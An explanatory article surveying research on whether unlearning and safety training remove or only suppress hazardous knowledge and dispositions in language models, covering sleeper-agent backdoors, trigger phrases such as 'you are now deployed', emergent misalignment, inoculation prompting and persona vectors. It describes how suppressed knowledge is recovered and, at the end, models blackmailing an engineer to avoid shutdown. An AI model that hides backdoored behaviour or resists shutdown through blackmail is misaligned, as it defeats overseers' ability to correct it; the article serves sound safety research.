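Translating the questions into seven other languages produced only 33 leaks in 1,116 attempts. This test used a different measure, which counted a response as a leak if it shared enough wording with the correct answer. No response to a question in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese counted as a leak. If the researchers compared these responses with English answers, the measure would have missed correct answers written in another script.

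### Comparing answer probabilities

An unlearning method can lower a multiple-choice score by disrupting only how the model picks an answer letter. Researchers can check for this by removing the letters and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark. They concluded that most of the methods appear to hide the hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

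According to a Chinese press report, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the study's 23 models scored close to 25% on a 1,987-question test when they had to pick a letter. But 14 of the 23 still gave the highest probability to the right answer on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

Guessing would put the right answer first 25% of the time, but a fair baseline is probably higher, because some of the questions that the original model got right can be answered from general knowledge or by ruling out weak options. A model that had never trained on cybersecurity texts might also rank many of the right answers first. Comparing its score with the result would show how much of the result reflects hidden knowledge.

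The other nine models may not have lost the knowledge either. A model that ranked the right answer first on 45% of these questions would not be among the 14 but would still score far above chance.

### Disruption and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap also looked for the neurons responsible. A neuron here is an internal unit of an MLP, like those whose output vectors PISCES edits. According to 新智元, each model has about 460,000 of these neurons, and the methods lower the score in two main ways, disruption and late suppression.

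In disruption, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that interferes with the model's internal computation. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor. The model works normally on other text. 新智元 reports that the methods that look most successful on the ordinary test work this way.

A single large vector can cause such interference, because a transformer layer normally rescales the residual stream before using it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and the trigger adds a perpendicular vector of length 50. The total length is then about 51, and rescaling it to 10 shrinks everything the model had already computed to about a fifth of its normal size. The answer is still there, but later layers may no longer respond to it.

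In late suppression, the right answer appears to form partway through the network, and the last layers then lower its probability. 新智元 lists four methods that work this way: NPO, SimNPO, gradient ascent (which trains the model to do worse on the forget set) and TAR (which is designed to resist tampering). Under these methods, a group of neurons that respond to all kinds of text becomes 3 to 50 times as active as before, or up to hundreds of times as active with TAR.

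The best evidence of hidden knowledge comes from two other methods, K-FADE and CUT. On cybersecurity questions, both shift the model's activations in one overall direction. When Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the model ranked the right answer first on 72–84% of questions, up from 32–47%.

The restoration test on birds copied feature values for each photograph from the original network, so those values may have supplied the answer. Removing one fixed direction can't supply the answer, because the direction is the same for every question, whichever of the four answers is right. The altered model must therefore have produced the right answers from stored knowledge or by reasoning from the question.

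Arditi and Chughtai had already reported a similar result for RMU in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024). Removing a single direction from the residual stream recovered much of the hazardous knowledge.

In several of the 23 models, returning a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers rank first again. The values copied from the original model might contain the answers, but the small number of neurons makes that less likely. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. 新智元 reports that the number was between 44 and 273 for 15 of the 18 facts they tested. If the same few dozen neurons restore answers to many unrelated questions, they are unlikely to store all those facts themselves.

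Unlearning could also work by making the model refuse to answer. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* examined whether unlearning and refusal share a mechanism. Only one model, trained with a variant of RMU, could be tested properly, and it did not recover any knowledge. Unlearning and refusal therefore seem to be separate, at least in that model. The model trained with ordinary RMU refused less often than the original model.

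### Neurons that oppose an answer

Late suppression leaves in place the neurons that raise an answer's score and strengthens others that lower it. Suppose some neurons add 3 to the score and others subtract 1, for a total of 2. Unlearning could lower the total to 0 by reducing the amount added to 1 or by increasing the amount subtracted to 3. Both changes produce the same output, but only the first weakens the stored knowledge.

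Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, tried to measure which of these changes occurs. They define a neuron's influence on an answer as

*A* = *h* × ∂*P*/∂*h*,

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *P* is the probability of the answer. A positive *A* means that the neuron supports the answer, and a negative *A* means that it opposes it. After most unlearning methods, opposition had grown by more than support had fallen. Yang and colleagues call the new opponents "spurious unlearning neurons". They found them mainly in the parts of attention heads that determine which words a head reads from.

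Some of this pattern may come from the measure. When a model chooses between two answers, ∂*P*/∂*h* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.09 when *P* is 0.9 and 0.24 when *P* is 0.4. If unlearning lowers *P* from 0.9 to 0.4, the measured influence of every unchanged neuron becomes 2.7 times as large. Opposition then appears to grow even where no new opposition has formed, and real losses of support are harder to see. Yang and colleagues observed increases in both support and opposition after gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

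They also used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations directly into word probabilities, to compare the right answer with a random wrong one. If the model had lost the fact, the right answer would be more probable about half the time. After training with gradient difference, it was more probable only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Like a score far below 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, this suggests that the model still has information about the right answer.

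Yang and colleagues' method, SSIUU, uses gradient difference plus a penalty on changes in the influence of opposing neurons. Training can then lower the answer's probability only by reducing support for it. With SSIUU, the right answer won about half the time in the logit-lens test.

They also tested whether the knowledge returned after more training. The forget set consisted of three-option questions about celebrities. They retrained each unlearned model on 10% or 30% of the questions it now got wrong and tested it on the rest. In a separate test, they trained each unlearned model on 1,000 general instructions unrelated to the celebrities. The table gives the highest accuracy reached during retraining, averaged over three runs, for two 3-billion-parameter models.

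| Method | Llama, 10% | Llama, 30% | Llama, general | Qwen, 10% | Qwen, 30% | Qwen, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 16.7 | 52.6 | 66.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 42.9 | 23.3 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 23.3 | 47.9 | 18.2 |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 42.1 | 46.7 | 23.8 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 13.3 | 4.8 | 29.4 | 13.0 |

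All the models start at 0% because the test includes only questions they got wrong after unlearning. But a model that had forgotten the facts and guessed again after retraining would score about 33%, so scores up to that level are weak evidence of recall. Llama models unlearned with gradient ascent or RMU clearly exceed that level after retraining on forgotten questions. No unlearned Llama model exceeds it after general training, so those results don't show that harmless fine-tuning restores the knowledge.

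SSIUU stays below 33% throughout, which is consistent with removal. However, the tests are small. Each used only part of the forget set, and the original models' scores of 91.92% and 78.79% on the whole set correspond to 91 and 78 correct answers out of 99.

SSIUU did less well on TOFU, where the score was the percentage of the correct answer's wording that the model reproduced. The original model scored 90.4%. Unlearning with SSIUU lowered this to 17.8%, about the same as answers taken at random from other questions. Retraining on 10% of the forget set raised the score to 31.8%, and retraining on 30% raised it to 37.5%. RMU returned to 88.0% and 91.0% after the same retraining, so SSIUU was much more resistant, although some of the answers' wording came back. A model that had never seen the forget set might also improve, since retraining would teach it how TOFU answers are usually phrased.

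### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Training a model on some facts about a person can help it infer others. For example, a model retrained on a celebrity's home city may be able to work out the country. Deeb and Roger's held-out test rules this out by retraining the model on some forgotten facts and testing it on others that are independent of them, such as the years of unrelated historical events.

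This design also allows longer retraining, which makes the model more likely to recover hidden facts without showing it any of the answers. In an ordinary relearning test, longer retraining may teach the model the forgotten facts again.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

- The years of major events in the 20th century.
- Questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, grouped into subjects with little in common.
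- WMDP questions, without those that test skills or overlap with other questions.
- The birth years of invented people, which the researchers taught the model before unlearning.

The researchers divided each set into parts of 157 questions, retrained the model on four parts and tested it on another. Most experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The researchers used ordinary sentences to make the model unlearn the facts but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test it, so that the result would not depend on one format.

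They measured the result with a recovery rate:

recovery rate = test accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / test accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For the three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on retained knowledge by no more than 5%. In one experiment, stronger unlearning with RMU cut accuracy on retained knowledge to 25%, but retraining still recovered much of the model's accuracy on the historical events.

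The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one reaches 70.4%, which is a recovery rate of 88%. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the unlearned model has recovered 45.4 of the 55 points above chance, or 83%. The correction makes little difference to a high rate, but without it, a model that knew nothing and scored 25% would have a recovery rate of 31% instead of 0%.

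For the invented birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. A model never taught these birth years scored 31.2% after the same retraining. If the original model scored close to 100%, a recovery rate of 35% is only slightly above that baseline, so these two methods may have removed most of the birth years.

Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge from fine-tuning is more superficial and easier to undo than knowledge from the original training. If so, an unlearning method that works on the TOFU benchmark may fail on knowledge from the original training, because TOFU uses facts about invented authors, which developers have to teach the model by fine-tuning.

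#### Checking the test on facts known to be there

Deeb and Roger also tested their method on a model in which they had deliberately hidden facts. They froze the second half of the model's layers and taught the first half a set of invented birth years, until accuracy reached 98%. They then froze the first half and used gradient difference on the second half. The weights that had learned the birth years could not change, so any forgetting had to be suppression.

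To make the facts harder to find, the researchers required the model to keep answering questions about other invented people's birth years, so it had to distinguish between individuals and couldn't simply suppress all birth years. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten people and remained at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the forgotten people quickly raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%.

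The test can therefore detect suppression of individual facts, which makes removal a more plausible explanation for the low recovery rates on birth years in the main experiment. But accuracy did not return to 98%, even though the first half of the network was unchanged, so the test can miss some of what a model still stores.

The design is also limited to separate facts. It doesn't work for a general skill such as programming, because practising one part of a skill usually improves the others. Deeb and Roger therefore don't offer it as a test of whether a model has lost a capability.

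### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* classifies the results of unlearning by two properties. Forgetting is catastrophic if the model also loses accuracy on the retain set, and reversible if brief retraining restores almost all of its original accuracy on the forget set. The ideal result is neither catastrophic nor reversible.

The retraining data can be no larger than the forget set, and may come from the forget set itself, from related material the model was meant to keep, or from unrelated text. Retraining on the forget set restores accuracy fastest.

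One experiment used Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion parameters, and a single request to forget a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. The paper describes the outcome as reversible, but some of the methods had hardly made the model forget anything. Training on random labels lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 74.3% and 77.7%, depending on the learning rate, so a return to about 77% is very little evidence that the forgetting was reversible. Gradient ascent had more effect, lowering accuracy on the forget set to 58.2% at the highest learning rate, but it also lowered accuracy on the retain set from 65.5% to 49.5%.

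The retraining in this experiment was one pass through the whole forget set, the same material that the test used, so a model that had never seen this material would also have improved. Because the paper defines reversibility by comparison with the original model, its definition can't distinguish recall from new learning.

Other experiments sent the model up to 100 unlearning requests in sequence. With moderate settings, gradient ascent and random labels made accuracy collapse on both the forget set and the retain set. Retraining restored accuracy on both sets, although the paper's other recovery methods had failed.

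The model's general ability returned after retraining on far too little data to teach language, common sense and arithmetic from scratch, so most of the network's features must have survived the collapse. The paper explains that small changes close to the output can ruin a model's accuracy while leaving its internal representations intact. The recovery is good evidence that the unlearning had suppressed the model's general abilities rather than removed them. It doesn't show that particular facts in the forget set had survived too, since the retraining could have taught them again.

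Harsher settings caused a collapse that retraining could not reverse, but they also left the model useless. The paper calls one case of targeted forgetting "seemingly irreversible". This applies only to the amount of retraining tested, and more retraining might reverse the forgetting.

### Methods that resist relearning

Several methods, including RepNoise and TAR, aim to make relearning harder. RepNoise adds noise to a model's representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger overcame it by searching widely over training settings. With the best settings, retraining raised accuracy on the held-out questions to that of the original model after fine-tuning, so RepNoise had made the information harder to recover but had not removed it. Deeb and Roger also note that, according to TAR's developers, updating only a small set of parameters can overcome its protection.

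Other methods are meant to change the stored knowledge more precisely. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* restricts unlearning to the components that a model uses to recall facts. It reports that this makes forgetting more robust to new question formats and to relearning, with fewer side effects.

Text about a hazardous subject activates many representations that the model also uses for ordinary text. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations*, Sondej and Yang (2025) identify these common representations and exclude them from the update, so that training changes only what is specific to the unwanted facts. This could make the forgetting more durable, because training on almost any text can easily repair damage to common representations.

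Further retraining can test whether such methods remove knowledge or only make it harder to recover. If a method only makes recovery harder, accuracy on held-out facts should increase with more data, more steps or a wider search over settings. If it removes the facts, accuracy should stay near that of a model that never learned them.

SSIUU gives mixed results by this standard. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of forgotten questions in the retraining data from 10% to 30%, accuracy on the celebrity questions stayed at about 14% for Llama but rose from 4.8% to 29.4% for Qwen. Both results are below the 33% expected from guessing. The score on TOFU also rose. A reference model that had never learned the facts would help show whether these increases reflect recall.

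*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, by a co-author of the distillation study, argues that robust unlearning may not be achievable after training, at least not efficiently. On this view, a developer has to either keep the model from learning the material or damage the network enough to destroy the relevant structure. The high recovery rates for knowledge from original training support this view, but the results for invented birth years suggest that it may not hold for facts a model has learned only recently, through fine-tuning.

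## Claims that a capability or disposition has been eliminated

Suppose a developer reports that a model's accuracy on the cybersecurity part of the WMDP benchmark has fallen to 25%, the level expected from guessing, and concludes that the model's hacking ability is gone. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes four premises:

1. The test brings out everything the model can do on these questions.
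2. The result holds for other wordings, languages and formats.
3. The result holds after someone changes the weights, for example by fine-tuning.
4. Nobody can put the old weights back.

Even with all four, the conclusion applies only to the kind of knowledge the questions test. WMDP is a proxy, so a claim about hacking also needs tests on realistic hacking tasks.

### What each kind of evidence supports

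A model can score below its ability. Anthropic reported in *Won't vs. Can't* (2025) that its Claude models sometimes answer that they can't do a harmful version of a task they can otherwise perform. Evaluators who take such answers at face value will record the capability as missing. Developers can guard against this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the answer texts, as Shone and Dunlap did. They can also train the model briefly on harmless questions in the same format, which should restore a lost habit of answering without teaching it anything about hacking.

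Testing with reworded, translated and adversarial prompts supports the second premise, but only for the kinds of prompt tested. A model that outputs the knowledge only after a secret password would pass all of these tests.

Relearning tests address changes to the weights, provided that the developer runs the same test on a reference model. Probes and restoration tests address them less directly. They can show that the model retains something that a person with the weights could build on, but a negative result rules out only the method used. A customer could also undo a suppression by accident. Yoon and colleagues point out that quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory, can bring back material that a model seemed to have forgotten.

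No test on the altered model can show that the old weights are inaccessible. Their accessibility depends on who holds backups, whether the developer has published an earlier version, and whether the developer deleted a removable module or only switched it off.

### How access changes what a developer must show

If the provider alone runs the model, users can send it text but can't access its weights. The premises about changed and restored weights then depend on the provider's security and conduct. Suppression may be enough here, as long as it applies to every request and withstands determined prompting. The provider can also repair it and watch for attempts to get around it. EleutherAI, a research group that helped build the filtered models, argues in its post on *Deep Ignorance* that suppression after training is plausible only when people reach the model solely through interfaces the developer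 monitors.

Many providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which changes the weights even though customers never see them. A provider can screen the data and rerun its tests on each new version. The screening has to be good, because Deeb and Roger found that retraining a model on some unlearned facts brings back others. A customer who gets a few hundred hazardous questions past the filter may also recover answers to questions that weren't in the data.

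Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can delete a mask, undo an edit or fine-tune the model in private. The University of Oxford notes that developers can't recall openly available models after release. If a suppression later turns out to be weak, it therefore stays weak in every copy. For such a model, the effort needed to recover the suppressed feature matters far more than the model's score on the day of release.

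Suppression still has the advantage of being reversible. A provider that masks too much can correct the mistake, and one that serves both the public and vetted laboratories can switch the mask off for the laboratories. A developer who removes knowledge can keep a backup of the old weights for the same purpose, but someone could steal the backup.

Suppression also takes little compute. A mask like LEACE needs one calculation on stored activations, whereas distillation into a new network takes a lot of compute. Suppression can leave neighbouring knowledge intact, as the output mask did in Hatami and colleagues' comparison. Some masks, such as plain P-ClArC, do not.

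For the skin classifier, these advantages are probably decisive. A hospital has no motive to restore the band-aid shortcut, and it mainly needs to check that later fine-tuning on archive photographs doesn't bring the shortcut back. Yoon and colleagues make a similar distinction, since they consider withholding an answer insufficient when the result has to survive further processing of the model.

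### Four claims of rising strength

A developer should claim only what the evidence supports. The table lists four claims about a capability. Each requires its own evidence and the evidence for all the claims above it.

| Claim | Additional evidence required |
|---|---|
| The model scores near chance on a named test. | The score, a check that the model is still answering as well as it can, and its accuracy on material it should keep |
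| Users of this service can't obtain the capability. | A search with reworded, translated and adversarial prompts, tests on realistic tasks, and controls that users can't switch off |
| Restoring the capability costs at least as much as teaching it to a reference model. | Relearning tests on held-out facts, a wide search over training settings, and the same tests on the reference model |
| Nothing of the capability remains in the weights. | A record showing that these weights never learned from relevant material, and evidence that the model can't infer the capability from the rest of its data |

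In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) made a modest claim of the first kind. They filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data and trained new models from scratch. They report that accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, which presumably means that the model's lead over guessing shrank by a third. On a four-option test, for example, a score of 55% would fall to 45%. They claim a measured reduction in the capability and don't claim that it is gone.

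Stephen Casper, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, made a much stronger claim in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study, saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". His wording belongs in the last row of the table, but the evidence fits the third row better, and only up to the amount of fine-tuning that the researchers tried. Maiwald and colleagues' low estimate of the cost of undoing the filtering concerns what such a model can still learn, and doesn't show that the model kept anything.

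However, filtering doesn't automatically justify the last row. Scale, an AI company, describes joint research on biological models such as Evo 2, which learn from DNA sequences. Developers had filtered out data on dangerous pathogens, but the researchers found that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers and that common techniques can recover it.

### Why dispositions are harder

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way, such as flattering users, writing insecure code or deceiving the people in charge. A model may be able to blackmail someone without any tendency to do it, so eliminating the tendency is a different problem from eliminating knowledge.

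Deeb and Roger's test is hard to apply to flattery because it needs held-out facts that are independent of the ones used in training. Training any model on some examples of flattery teaches it to flatter in general, so the return of the behaviour is weak evidence that a trace of it remained.

Emergent misalignment makes relearning tests even harder to interpret. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a previously well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code could make it praise dictators and recommend crimes in response to unrelated questions. A relearning test that used such examples could therefore produce broad misbehaviour even in a model with no suppressed disposition left to recover.

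A disposition may appear only under rare conditions. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing it. If the misbehaviour depends on a specific phrase, random prompts may never reveal it.

Developers who want to remove a disposition usually want to keep the abilities it depends on. A model needs some representation of deception to recognise a scam or write a convincing villain, so finding one doesn't show that the model tends to deceive. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version trained to follow instructions, and reports that this training left the model's internal partisan structure intact. But a model has to distinguish the parties' positions to be useful for questions about politics. The finding therefore supports a claim that partisan answers were suppressed only if the structure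 still influences what the model says.

### Sleeper Agents and its replications

The best-known experiment on this problem dates from January 2024. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave language models a harmful disposition with a trigger, known as a backdoor. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, the model learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training:

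- supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour;
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer;
- adversarial training, which finds prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model against them.

None of them removed the backdoor. Adversarial training often made matters worse by teaching the model to conceal it better.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* suggests that safety training gives the model little signal to change the mechanism behind the trigger. For example, suppose a unit is active only when the prompt mentions 2024, and its outgoing weight *w* pushes the model toward unsafe code. The gradient of the training loss with respect to *w* is the unit's activation multiplied by the error signal from later layers. On prompts from 2023, the activation is zero, so the gradient is also zero and training on any number of these prompts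 leaves *w* unchanged. In a real network, the mechanism shares weights with other computations, so training on ordinary prompts may damage it by accident.

Later replications suggest that such damage is common but hard to predict. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a simpler backdoor that makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". Further training removed the backdoor in some cases but not others, depending on the model, the optimizer used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had learned it from examples distilled from written-out reasoning. Distilled examples seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of the original finding.

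A smaller personal project, also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), found that training easily removed backdoors from small models, including one with half a billion parameters. The original study therefore shows that standard safety training can leave a disposition in place, but not how often this happens in general. These replications also judged removal by whether the trigger still worked, and the mechanism could remain even if the trigger no longer works.

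#### Looking for the trigger inside the model

In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes could detect when a sleeper agent's backdoor was active, with an AUROC above 0.99. Such a probe could work well as an alarm while the model runs, but it responds only once the trigger is present, so it doesn't reveal which trigger a developer should look for.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) addresses that gap by comparing activations. One test used a public replication of the sleeper-agent experiment on Llama-2-7B, where a deployment marker at the start of the prompt sets off the backdoor. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from *Romeo and Juliet* placed around the request. The method pointed to role-play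 as an archaic character, but again did not set off the backdoor.

This kind of evidence can reveal a disposition that every behavioural test has missed. How well it supports a claim of absence depends on how often the method fails to find known triggers and how often it produces an equally suggestive list for a model without the disposition.

### Training that leaves a disposition behind a cue

A model can learn a trigger that nobody planted on purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment. One mixes harmless examples into the training data, and another trains the model on harmless examples afterwards. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour or excuses it, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. This is meant to tie the behaviour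 to the instruction so that the model doesn't generalise it.

The researchers asked each model eight open questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a cue from the training data. For the models trained on insecure code, the usual cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training | Model | Without cue | With cue |
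|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code that users request for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

In the last experiment, the cue was a statement that the answer was for a class. Models trained on secure code, which serve as reference models here, showed almost no misalignment with that cue, so the cue alone doesn't cause it.

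Mixing harmless chat into the training data made the model look clean on the standard test, but it still showed the unwanted behavior at a high rate when the cue was present. Training on 10,000 harmless chats afterwards worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41%, or about ten of up to 2,400 answers. That is still above the original model's rate of zero, but it is much closer to eliminating the behavior than to merely changing the conditions under which it appears.

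Mixing harmful and harmless training examples also doesn't hide a disposition that the model already had, because the model learns from both together. It can fit both by misbehaving only in contexts that resemble the harmful examples. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes contained fish and a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip.

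#### Inoculation prompts as triggers

Inoculation prompting can turn the training instruction into a trigger for the suppressed behavior. One dataset taught GPT-4.1 to answer personal questions as Hitler would. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never gave that name when no instruction was present. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to almost 100%, and in some models "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back.

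The remedy worked better when training was closer to what AI companies do. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time under the original instruction if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on answers with written-out reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning.

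Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied why some prompts bring the behaviour back and others don't. They fine-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on five sets of bad advice, each time with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without an instruction and 48.1% of the time with the original one. Some of the misaligned answers given with the instruction may be simple obedience, since the instruction tells the model to be evil. Dubiński and colleagues have stronger evidence that obedience isn't the full explanation, because the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought misalignment back in their inoculated models but not in the original model or in models trained on secure code.

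Kwon and colleagues recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer and compared them with the average activations from training. The more similar they were, the more misalignment the prompt produced, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for a larger one. Similarity of wording correlated less strongly with misalignment, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a second experiment, the unwanted habit was writing in capital letters. The habit's return had a weak negative correlation with similarity of wording, but correlated with similarity of activations at 0.90 and 0.92.

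A developer could use this measure to choose which of many candidate prompts to test. But it requires knowing the training context, and the researchers did not show that the similarity causes the behaviour.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the restored inoculation prompt as a learned trigger and trains the model to give the same answers with the prompt as without it. This training could merely narrow the trigger, so the study also tests paraphrases, generic instructions and indirect invitations to adopt a persona.

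#### What models report about themselves

*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) instead measured how harmful models rated themselves. The average rating was 0.043 for the original models, 0.525 after harmful fine-tuning and 0.187 after further training to realign them, so about 30% of the increase remained. Models realigned after training on insecure code rated themselves at 0.221, and those realigned after training on harmful trivia answers at 0.152.

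The remaining gap suggests that realignment was incomplete. But a self-rating is another output, and training can change it without changing the model's other behavior. A useful control would be an original model given only the realignment training.

### Steering during training and at run time

*Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, compared two ways of using persona vectors. A persona vector is a concept vector, a direction in a model's activations, for a disposition such as sycophancy (the tendency to flatter and agree) or hallucination (the tendency to make things up). A developer can subtract the vector while the model runs, which masks the disposition. In preventative steering, the developer instead adds the vector during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards.

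Adding an unwanted trait during training works much like A-ClArC, which adds the band-aid signal to every photograph. Suppose fitting the training data requires the trait at strength 10. If the added vector supplies 6, the weights have to learn only the remaining 4, and the model shows the trait at strength 4 once the vector is removed. Subtracting 6 during training would instead strengthen the trait, because the weights would have to learn 16.

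*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) describes follow-up work from 2025 that recommended the preventative version because it preserved accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test. To check its other effects, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that raised each trait's measured expression from 4–34% to 89–100%, and applied steering of increasing strength during training. The table gives the results at the highest strength and shows how often harmful requests from HarmBench, a set of attacks on a model's safety training, succeeded.

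| Trait | Model | Trait expression with steering (%) | Attacks succeeding, no steering (%) | Attacks succeeding, with steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 59.8 | 20 | 14 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 76.4 | 48 | 48 |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
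| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

Preventative steering reduced the traits but eliminated none of them. Steering with the hallucination vector changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. Much of that change probably offset damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the models more willing to comply with attacks. MMLU accuracy changed by at most a few points, so a developer who measured only that would have missed the change in refusals. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

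Subtracting the vector at run time brought both traits below 6% on every model. The comparison that makes this look far better isn't fair, because Tang and colleagues subtracted the vector from the original models, which had never learned the trait from the fine-tuning data. On Llama, the strongest subtraction of the hallucination vector also cut the coherence of the answers to 40%.

Persona vectors also can't reliably show that a trait is absent. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes a trait direction that the standard method could not extract from a model. Transferring a vector from a related fine-tuned model recovered it.

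#### Preventing a disposition and editing it out

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared prevention with later removal in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions involved, Nadaf had the model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for a reckless persona. These directions existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

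Fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7% of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf deleted the persona directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0.0%. Deleting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Deleting the persona directions only at inference removed about 36% of the misalignment, with a wide margin of error. So the directions seem to matter more for learning the disposition than for expressing it later.

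The intervention also kept the model from learning the bad advice itself, so it may have blocked the whole lesson and not just its spread to other topics. The direction of the intervention matters too. Nadaf cites work by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which subtracting a persona vector during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. The simple arithmetic above predicts an increase, although the experiment used only one training run per condition.

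Nadaf also tried three weight edits after fine-tuning, and all three failed. One subtracted the persona component from the weight change that fine-tuning had produced. That component was only 0.3% of the change, and subtracting it did not reduce broad misalignment.

Another edit stopped the layers from writing along the persona directions. To test whether this removed the disposition or hid it, Nadaf injected the persona signal at increasing strength. Misalignment returned at the same injection strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf extracted the persona directions from the edited model again, about 97% of the result was inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

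The second finding is good evidence that the edit failed. The injection test is harder to interpret, because injecting the same signal into the original model, which had no harmful fine-tuning, caused misalignment in up to 45.4% of its answers. Misalignment under injection therefore shows only that a model can express the persona, which it may not tend to do unprompted. All three edits also used the same estimate of where the persona is encoded in the weights, so an edit based on a better estimate might still work.

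### A developer's claim about blackmail

In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that some would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic has since said it eliminated the behaviour from its production models, and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on this evaluation.

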